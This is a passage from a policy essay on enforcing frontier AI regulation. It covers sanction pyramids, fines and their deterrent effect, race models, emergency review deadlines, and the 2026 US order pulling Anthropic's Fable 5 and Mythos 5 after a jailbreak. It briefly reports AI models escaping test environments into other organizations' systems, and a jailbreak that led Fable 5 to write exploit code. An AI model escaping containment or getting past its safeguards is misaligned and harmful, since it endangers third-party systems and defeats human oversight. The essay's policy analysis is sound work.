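*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory of how to move between sanctions. It arranges them in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, its permanent loss. The pyramid narrows because regulators should use the severe sanctions rarely. A regulator starts at the base, moves up if the company does not cooperate and moves back down when it does.

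Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion takes few resources, and that punishing well-meaning companies makes them resentful and less open. But persuasion works best when the company knows that the regulator can do much worse. They also warned against giving a regulator a drastic penalty, such as closing the company, as its only sanction. The regulator will hesitate to use it for an ordinary breach, and the company knows this.

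The only penalty SB 53 provides is a fine, so if a developer pays the first one and keeps violating the law, California can only fine it again. The EU's powers are closer to an enforcement pyramid, with requests for information at the base and withdrawal of a model near the top.

A developer can exploit the pyramid by breaching a norm once, knowing that the first breach brings only a warning. Frontier developers release only a few models a year, so an agency that starts again at the base with each release may never reach the serious sanctions. An earlier warning should therefore count against the developer for a fixed period, even if the next breach concerns a different norm.

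Braithwaite later described starting at the base of the enforcement pyramid as a presumption that a regulator can override for good reasons. For an agency that regulates AI, the clearest reason is harm that could become severe before a warning takes effect. If a developer's agents are breaking into hospital servers, the agency should restrict the model first and discuss the developer's compliance plan afterwards. Another reason is deliberate concealment. A company that falsified its test results already knew the rules, so explaining them again will achieve little. Skipping steps does not lower the standard of proof, which is still much higher for a ban than for a short interim measure.

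### Penalties in force

California's attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, depending on severity. New York's RAISE Act sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither the RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 applies until 2027. The Illinois audits should add to deterrence by making it more likely that someone finds a breach.

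The EU's maximum is far higher. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for an intentional or negligent breach, up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

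The €15 million figure matters most to small companies. Northfield, the invented start-up, has annual revenue of $40 million, so a fine of that size would take more than a third of it. Fines must be proportionate, so the actual amount should normally be lower.

Four kinds of failure can lead to the same maximum fine:

- breaking the act's rules for general-purpose models;
- ignoring a request for information, or answering it misleadingly;
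- refusing access for an evaluation;
- failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested.

A developer therefore can't reduce its maximum fine by refusing to show its records. The power to request records is broad, but the European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and ask for access to its source code.

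*Article 93* gives the European Commission the strongest measures. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also start a structured dialogue, and if the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter, so a cooperative developer can avoid the more severe measures. However, the fine for refusing a withdrawal request under Article 101 has the same 3 percent maximum, so a developer whose model earns more than that could profit by keeping it on sale and paying the fine. The Commission would have to fine the developer repeatedly to remove this incentive.

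Other parts of the AI Act set higher maximum fines. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover for breaking the ban on "nudification" systems, which took effect on December 2, 2026. The maximum fine for the maker of such a system is thus more than twice that for a frontier developer that fails to assess catastrophic risks.

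### Enforcement so far

EU rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

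The most advanced cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December 2026 but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the answers. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that both companies had replied on November 24 and that neither had been sanctioned.

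The cases are legally difficult because the AI Act exempts some research done before a product reaches the market, and the companies could argue that the escapes happened during such research. But developers of the riskiest models must also assess and reduce the risks of developing them, and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

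The Commission could have up to ten years to fine a developer under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Its right to impose a fine would expire after five years, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period. This would prevent a developer from escaping a fine by prolonging the investigation, but it would also leave an innocent company under suspicion for longer.

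### Bodies that can test but not punish

Few governments outside the United States and China have powers like the EU's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer by its definition, including Britain, Japan and Brazil. It lists 136 provisions on evaluating AI, but only six are binding law. Only two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require developers to evaluate their own models.

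Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but companies choose which models to submit, and the institute can't compel them to change anything. Bills in Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya would create binding duties for developers, but none had passed when the survey closed at the end of July 2026.

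Governments can also put pressure on developers through purchasing and informal guidance. Japan requires tests of generative AI that its government buys, and repeats the checks after a major update. These rules bind only companies that sell to the government, but an agency that can't fine those companies can still make them lose a customer. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The survey shows how rarely evaluators have enforcement powers, but it may therefore understate how much influence some of them have.

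The EU has the reverse problem, since its evaluation unit has strong powers but few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. A team that small can examine only a few models thoroughly, so a careless developer is less likely to be caught.

### When a fine deters

The deterrence condition for two competing developers also works for fines in dollars. Let *F* be the fine, *G* the gain from the breach and *p* once more the chance that the agency catches a developer in breach. With no false designations, the fine deters when

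*pF* > *G*

For a developer with annual revenue of $47 billion, California's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, equals about 11 minutes of revenue. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $1.41 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

Now suppose that the developer releases a model early by skipping a test. If this raises its revenue by 1 percent for a week, it gains about $9 million. If it raises revenue by 10 percent for a month, the gain is about $400 million. These figures overstate the profit, since running a model costs money, but they show how large the difference between the two fines is:

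| Gain from the breach | Chance of being fined needed with a $1 million fine | Chance needed with a $1.41 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Over 50% | Over 0.04% |
| $9 million | Even certainty is not enough | Over 0.6% |
| $400 million | Even certainty is not enough | Over 28% |
| $2 billion | Even certainty is not enough | Even certainty is not enough |

California could fine this developer for several violations, but even ten would cost it less than two hours of revenue. The state's fines can deter a developer from leaving out a report that would cost little to write, but not, by themselves, from releasing a valuable model a month early.

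The EU maximum may also be smaller in practice than it looks, because the Commission calculates it from the preceding year's turnover. If this developer's revenue had been $10 billion the year before, the maximum would be $300 million, which it now earns in a little over two days. A legislature could correct for fast growth by using turnover from either the previous year or the latest twelve months, whichever is higher.

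### How often a penalty has followed

The table is useful only with a rough estimate of *p*. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI-related harms and controversies. They developed categories of response by hand from 200 cases, then used a language model to find those responses in all the incidents.

| Response | Incidents | Share |
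|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Punitive consequence, such as a fine, ban or dismissal | 114 | 11% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

Regulators and other government bodies imposed 101 of the 114 punitive consequences. Many of these had little to do with frontier developers. Sweden's privacy authority, for example, fined the national police for using facial recognition without proper authorization.

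The 11 percent is not a direct estimate of *p*. Some of the incidents broke no law, which makes enforcement look weaker than it was. But the figure is also too high in one respect, because the database omits incidents that never became public, and a developer may hope that nobody will discover its breach. The language model's coding also matched that of human coders on only 87 percent of the responses in a test sample, so the counts of rare outcomes are rough.

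If the chance of a penalty were one in ten, a $1.41 billion fine would deter only breaches worth less than $141 million, or about one day's revenue. To deter a gain of $400 million, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion, which is 8.5 percent of this developer's turnover and above even the EU's 7 percent maximum for banned practices. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 30 percent would deter as much as tripling the fine, without making mistaken fines larger. For large developers, spending on auditors and inspectors is therefore probably better than raising maximum fines.

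Restricting the model until the developer completes the missing test can also remove the head start that made the breach profitable, so the agency doesn't have to calculate what that head start was worth. But the agency must act before the developer has won the customers it wanted.

### When developers can stay out

A large fine may also deter careful developers from joining a voluntary scheme, because they fear being fined by mistake.

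*The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an unsigned draft that the discussion site LessWrong rejected automatically, works out this trade-off. The draft has no authority as research, but its algebra is easy to check. A developer can join and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay out and receive nothing. Let *V* be the value of membership, *C* the cost of following the rules, and *q* the chance that the agency wrongly fines a developer that follows them. Here *G* is the total gain from cheating, including the saved cost of compliance and after paying to hide the breach. Honest membership is the best choice when both of these conditions hold:

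(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *G*

*qF* < *V* − *C*

The first is the familiar deterrence condition, which sets a minimum fine. The second sets a maximum, above which careful developers stay out. In the draft's example, with amounts in billions of euros, membership is worth 0.48 and compliance costs 0.20. Cheating gains 0.45 in total, and the agency catches half of all cheats. The table adds two other rates of mistaken fines to the draft's 6 percent:

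| Chance of a mistaken fine (*q*) | Fine must be above | Fine must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €0.92 billion | €28 billion |
| 6% | €1.02 billion | €4.67 billion |
| 20% | €1.50 billion | €1.40 billion |

In the last row, no fine works, because any fine large enough to stop cheating also keeps careful developers from joining. With these figures, this happens once the agency wrongly fines more than about 19 percent of the developers that follow the rules. A more accurate agency can choose from a much wider range of fines, so accuracy helps it recruit members as well as deter cheats.

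The value of membership may also depend on who else has joined. A developer gains little from promising to test carefully if its main rivals have not promised the same. The draft assumes that the value of membership rises steadily with the share of frontier AI that the scheme covers and verifies. With a fine of €1.46 billion, joining is worthwhile only when that share exceeds 36 percent. The first members may therefore need another reason to join, such as preference in government purchasing.

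This problem is serious for voluntary testing like Britain's, because a company that feared a fine could stop submitting its models. It matters much less under a statute. Meta refused to sign the EU code but still had duties under the AI Act. A developer can avoid those duties only by leaving the European market, which would cost most large companies far more than the risk of a mistaken fine.

### Models of an AI race

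The calculations so far cover one developer at a time. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models how sanctions affect developers that compete and copy whatever succeeds.

Two developers race to complete *W* steps. In each round, a safe developer pays a small cost and advances one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a large prize, *B*, and they share it if they tie. But with probability *r*, a disaster or setback destroys all of an unsafe winner's gains. Developers tend to imitate those that earned more.

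If the prize is much larger than the income during the race, two safe developers each earn about *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast, but keep the prize only with probability 1 − *r*, so each earns (1 − *r*)*sB*/2*W*. The pair is better off being safe when

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*

But a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the race, and the unsafe one expects (1 − *r*)*sB*/*W*. When both kinds of rival are equally common, safety earns more only if

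*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent:

| Risk of disaster | Better for both developers together | What developers tend to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Sanctions are needed only in the middle row, where competition leads developers to a result that is worse for both. In the model, a safe developer can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, but this also slows the punisher. Punishment reduces unsafe development in the middle row, and strong punishment can help even when it slows both developers equally. When the risk is below 33 percent, unsafe development is faster and better for both, but punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little still reduces it. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

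Han and colleagues also test rewards, which safe developers use to speed each other up. Rewards usually reduce unsafe development less than punishment does in the middle row, but they don't cause over-regulation when the risk is low. The researchers therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when there is early evidence of high risk. A government could reward a careful developer with a faster review or earlier access to public computing resources.

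The model's conclusions don't change when unsafe developers can be caught and lose their income from that round, because only speed matters in a short race for a huge prize. This supports sanctions that slow a developer down, such as a delayed release, over fines that are small compared with what the winner expects to earn.

The model leaves out harm to the public, so it overstates the danger of over-regulation when risks are catastrophic. In the model, the unsafe developer loses its prize in a disaster, and nobody else is harmed. If each disaster also did the public harm worth nine times the lost prize, the risk above which safety is better for everyone would fall from 33 percent to about 3 percent. Much of the speed that counts as harmless in the model would then be worth preventing.

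### Sanctions only for broken promises

A second version of the model offers a way to avoid over-regulation without knowing the risk in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can agree to be safe before they race. The other developer or an institution can slow down anyone who breaks the agreement. A developer that openly refuses to agree faces no sanction, but many otherwise safe developers will then be unsafe in return.

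When the risk is low, developers that openly take risks do well, so sanctions do not prevent useful speed. When the risk is moderate, developers that keep their agreements and punish cheats can become more common, and unsafe development becomes rarer. But if punishment is too weak, some developers make agreements and then break them, so the approach still depends on someone being able to detect and punish cheats.

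This result supports penalties for breaking a public safety commitment. It gives weaker support for letting developers refuse to make one, because the model again leaves out harm to outsiders. A developer that announces it will skip tests for biological weapons is just as dangerous as one that skips them secretly. A government can require a few tests of every developer and also sanction those that break any further commitments they make.

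### How people behave in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested a similar race with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysing the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, participants could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised participants' risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

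People did not choose safety significantly more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted they would. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The rival's behaviour was the best predictor of unsafe choices. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had just done so, and those who were behind also tended to choose it more often.

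This suggests raising an already large penalty may achieve little if developers believe their rivals are cutting corners. An agency might do more by showing quickly that it has checked those rivals, or by stopping a rival that got ahead by skipping a test. The evidence is tentative, because the researchers looked for the effect of rivals' behaviour only after their main predictions had failed. The participants also risked a setback rather than a regulator's fine, and none had a company at stake.

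## How quickly sanctions should follow

Four separate intervals determine how soon a sanction arrives and how long a mistaken one lasts.

### Four clocks

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer breaches the norm | The agency learns of the breach |
| Decision | The agency learns of the breach | The agency decides on a sanction |
| Effect | The agency decides | The developer has to stop, pay or lose sales |
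| Review | The sanction takes effect | Someone independent of the agency has checked it |

Suppose a developer skips a test and releases a model early, which earns it an extra $9 million a week until a sanction takes effect. A whistleblower reports this to the agency 120 days after the release, the agency takes 60 days to decide, and the developer then gets ten days' notice, as the law requires. By day 190 the developer has gained about $244 million. Abolishing the notice period would only reduce this to $231 million. An auditor who checked every release within 30 days would reduce it to $129 million, even with the same decision and notice periods.

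Speeding up one stage of the process can also fail to bring sanctions sooner. If an agency updates its list in February, June and October, finishing an investigation in March instead of April doesn't change the date of the listing. Similarly, American mine inspectors issued citations promptly, but this did not speed up sanctions while operators could keep contested violations out of the count.

The faster a reviewer can free an innocent developer, the less certain an agency needs to be before imposing a sanction. The required certainty is *C* / (*C* + *L*), where *C* is the harm to an innocent developer and *L* is the harm averted. Faster review reduces *C* and leaves *L* unchanged. Suppose a suspension costs a developer $4 million a day and would avert $100 million in harm. If a reviewer frees an innocent developer after five days, *C* is $20 million and the agency needs to be only 17 percent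 sure. If the review takes 180 days, *C* is $720 million and the agency needs to be 88 percent sure. An agency that wants to act on early, incomplete evidence therefore needs a fast and competent reviewer.

Ordinary courts are slow by this standard. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) concerns the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on February 27 and March 3. Kelley (2026) reported the judge's decision on August 28, six months after the first date, in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September, a divided appeals court panel sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

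### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market about a day after a cabinet member heard of a possible flaw. The two share an underlying model, and Anthropic had released both on June 9. It offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave only a few trusted partners access to Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

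Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the flaw was a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found it. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon notified Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also brought up the jailbreak on a June 11 call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

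Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. Accounts differ on when they set the 90-minute deadline. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government set it in a call at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave no details of the threat. That deadline would have passed almost three hours before the company received a written order. The Decoder instead ties the deadline to the formal order, which arrived at about 5:20 p.m. Users lost access at about 10 p.m., so by that account Anthropic missed the deadline by about three hours.

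The order was an *is-informed letter*, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice" (News Times, 2026), and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

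Under American export rules, releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by June 16. On June 26 Lutnick let organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

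*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, sets out the terms of release. Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or "should circumstances change". Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

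### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials considered Mythos more capable than any rival model, so a weakness in Fable's safeguards worried them more than a similar weakness elsewhere. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the administration, claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

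Officials had also lost trust in the company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes an earlier threat of export controls, made after the White House learned that a foreign organization with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had ended that access without needing to be threatened. After the June order, a senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*.

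Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. It also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

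Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was disproportionate. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the federal testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI's view carries some weight because it belongs to the department that issued the order.

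The comparison with other models matters most, because if anyone could get the same code from an unrestricted model, taking Fable away prevented very little. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself, after the order, and it covers only what Amazon's researchers had already extracted. Officials could reasonably worry that someone with more time would use a similar technique to get something worse.

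### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

Both depend on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A person who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer, but the model's files stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, cite three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the Commerce Department concluded that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. They add that Congress is considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that current law doesn't cover it.

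*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the government's authority at least plausible. Export law can clearly cover a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and it might also cover answers containing information needed to build cyberweapons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. It adds that the military-intelligence rule covers specific countries, while the order applied to all foreign nationals.

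No court resolved these doubts. Legion LegalTech, a customer whose Canadian developers had lost access, sued on June 23. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the company withdrew its claims days after the government rescinded the order. A sanction that lasts only 18 days can easily end before a judge rules on whether the agency acted lawfully.

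### What the speed gained and cost

Amazon found the jailbreak within two days of the release, the government decided about a day after Jassy's call, and the models were offline less than five hours after the letter. These steps were very fast, but nobody had a deadline for reviewing the order.

If the jailbreak had given the public access to Mythos-level hacking, this speed could have prevented serious attacks. The order also put strong pressure on Anthropic, which trained the new classifier and promised the government more access before future releases. A request might have achieved the same, but officials insist they had already made one. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix the problem.

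The harm fell mostly on people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic says Fable had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Companies that used Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost it for two weeks or more. Customers abroad also learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight, which gives them a reason to keep a Chinese or open model ready.

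Two more days might have prevented much of this. CAISI could have tried the jailbreak on several models, and Anthropic could have blocked the technique or switched off the affected ability while everyone kept using the rest of Fable. The 90-minute deadline left Anthropic only enough time to turn the models off.

The public has not seen the full technical evidence, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the jailbreak was. It is also not known whether an attacker ever used it, or why officials applied the order to allies as well as adversaries. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) reproduces the questions that four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick on June 18. The members asked which tests supported the order, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and what criteria and timeline would apply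 to lifting the controls. The release letter gave no criteria for reimposing the controls. Fortune (2026) concluded that the United States was still operating essentially a licensing regime, with rules that officials seemed to be improvising.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy had acted quickly against an AI service three years earlier. On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante used Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which allows an authority to limit or ban data processing. It objected to the leak, the lack of age checks, and the lack of a legal basis for using personal data in training. OpenAI soon blocked Italian users.

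The Garante's president signed the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases. Such an order becomes void unless the authority's full board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within 30 days. In April the board published conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by April 30. For example, OpenAI had to explain more clearly how it used data and let people object to that use. ChatGPT returned on April 28. The full investigation took until December 2024, when the Garante announced a €15 million fine and OpenAI said it would appeal.

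The Garante was even faster with DeepSeek. On January 28, 2025, it asked the company which personal data it collected and where it stored them, and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante used the same power to block the processing of Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could reportedly still use it. The urgent order against ChatGPT had started a negotiation that ended within a month, but a fast order could not produce the same result with DeepSeek because the company denied that the Garante had any authority over it.

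### The blocks on Grok

From late December 2025, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of women and sometimes children into sexualized images. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on January 3 and January 8, 2026. It judged their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11, both under existing laws on unlawful online content. The Philippines blocked it a few days later.

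X announced on January 14 that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The Philippines restored access on January 21, Malaysia on January 23 and Indonesia, conditionally, on February 1.

Other governments left the service running while they investigated. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on January 12, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on January 26. Because several governments put pressure on X at the same time, nobody can tell how much the blocks contributed to its change of policy. The EU's ban on "nudification" systems, which would have covered some of this conduct directly, took effect only in December.

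| Case | Legal basis | Time before the order | Time to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data protection | 10 days after the leak | 29 days |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Data protection | 2 days after the first questions | No quick return |
| Grok, Indonesia | Online content | About 2 weeks after the abuse spread | 22 days, with conditions |
| Grok, Malaysia | Online content | 8 days after the first notice | 12 days |
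| Fable 5, United States | Export control | About 1 day after Jassy's call | 19 days |

The Grok cases were the easiest to decide quickly because regulators could establish the harm by looking at the images. A jailbreak is harder to assess because the same answer may help an attacker or a defender. Yet the US government decided on Fable faster than Malaysia decided on Grok. An agency with uncertain technical evidence should normally take longer to decide, unless the possible harm is severe and imminent.

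### Emergency powers with short reviews

American aviation law shows how to combine an immediate order with a fast review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate. An appeal normally keeps the certificate valid until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, has decided. In an emergency the FAA's order takes effect at once, but section 44709 of title 49 of the US Code then sets three deadlines:

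- the certificate holder has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency;
- the NTSB must answer within five days of the request, and if it finds no emergency, the order is on hold during the appeal;
- the NTSB must decide the whole appeal within 60 days of its filing.

The five-day review covers only whether the order has to apply immediately, which the NTSB can decide much sooner than it can establish everything the pilot did. Under the same deadlines, Anthropic could have had an answer by June 19, eleven days before Lutnick lifted the controls. An American agency that acts before a hearing must also satisfy a constitutional test, which is easier if a prompt review follows.

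US health care inspectors find *immediate jeopardy* when a provider's violation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury, harm, impairment or death. If they find it in a nursing home, the authorities must either appoint a temporary manager to remove the danger or end the home's agreement with Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, within 23 days of the last day of the inspection (Code of Federal Regulations, title 42, section 488.410). If the violations do not put residents in immediate jeopardy, the home may have up to six months to correct them.

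The 23 days begin with the inspection rather than the agency's decision, so officials who are slow with their paperwork have less time left to act. The 90-day rule for failing banks limits delay by bank regulators in a similar way. A home can also avoid the fast track by removing the danger, even if it still has smaller problems to correct. Medicare can keep paying for up to 30 days for patients the home admitted before termination, which gives them time to move. A law on AI models could similarly let existing customers keep using a restricted model for a short time if their use is harmless.

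*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes comparable deadlines for frontier models. A new agency would review an acute threat within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent validation and published a written determination within 30 days. Less serious problems would have milder remedies. For a narrow jailbreak, for example, the remedy could be a software patch and monitoring.

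Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because the agency would check only one specific claim, using results it already had from testing the model before release. This works only if the agency has done that testing and has enough staff. Rasser would build the agency on CAISI, which has about 30 people.

Rasser's 30-day limit would not have brought Fable back sooner, because the government lifted the controls after 18 days. The 72-hour check, however, might have led to a narrower order or none. A fast-moving industry also needs aviation's shorter deadline, since a wrongly restricted developer can lose many customers in 30 days.

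Fast sanctions limit the harm from a violation and the developer's gain from it, which is a stronger argument for speed than the evidence from criminal justice that advocates sometimes cite. In a trial in Hawaii, swift, certain but short jail stays sharply reduced drug use and new arrests among people on probation, but a larger trial in four other states found no overall reduction in new arrests. Both trials concern individuals, many of them with drug problems, and offer little guidance on how a company with lawyers and a release schedule would respond.

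### A timetable for a grave case

Suppose a security company reports that a jailbreak makes the newest model from Calder, the fictional established developer, write working attacks on hospital software. The agency tested the model before release, and no attack is under way yet.

| Time after the report | Step | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | The agency sends Calder the evidence and asks it to fix the problem or switch off the affected feature | Calder can act faster than any order, but only if it knows what is wrong |
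| Hour 24 | Calder replies with a fix or its objections | One day is enough to try the reported prompts and block the most obvious ones |
| Day 3 | A separate team finishes testing the jailbreak on Calder's model and on rival models, and the agency decides | The team is checking one claim, and the rival models show whether an order would prevent any harm |
| Day 4 | A narrow order takes effect, with written conditions for lifting it | Hospitals and other customers get a day to switch to another model |
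| Day 5 | Calder's time to request an emergency review ends | It has had 48 hours since it received the order, as in aviation |
| Day 10 | An independent reviewer rules on whether the order must apply immediately | Five days limit the damage if the agency was wrong |
| Day 33 | The order lapses unless the agency has published a full written finding | Thirty days allow more thorough tests, and the lapse penalizes the agency for delay |
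| Day 65 | The reviewer decides any appeal that Calder filed on day 5 | Sixty days leave time for witnesses and technical evidence |

If Calder submits a fix after the order, the agency should test it within three days so that customers do not have to wait longer for a finished repair. If attacks on hospitals have already begun, the agency should issue the order first and finish the tests within 72 hours, while the order is in force. The deadlines for review then run from the date of that order.

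### A timetable for a paperwork failure

Northfield's missing summary is the milder case, and the dates come from its specimen entry. The cure period, the daily fine and the contract ban are all hypothetical.

| Day | Step | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (April 3) | Northfield releases the model without the summary | |
| 7 (April 10) | The agency notices the omission and writes to Northfield | A weekly check of a few developers' websites costs very little |
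| 17 (April 20) | Northfield replies | Ten days are enough to find a missing document or explain its absence |
| 29 (May 2) | The agency publishes its finding | A second official has time to check the evidence and Northfield's reply |
| 59 (June 1) | The cure period ends | Northfield needs time to decide which security details it can safely publish |
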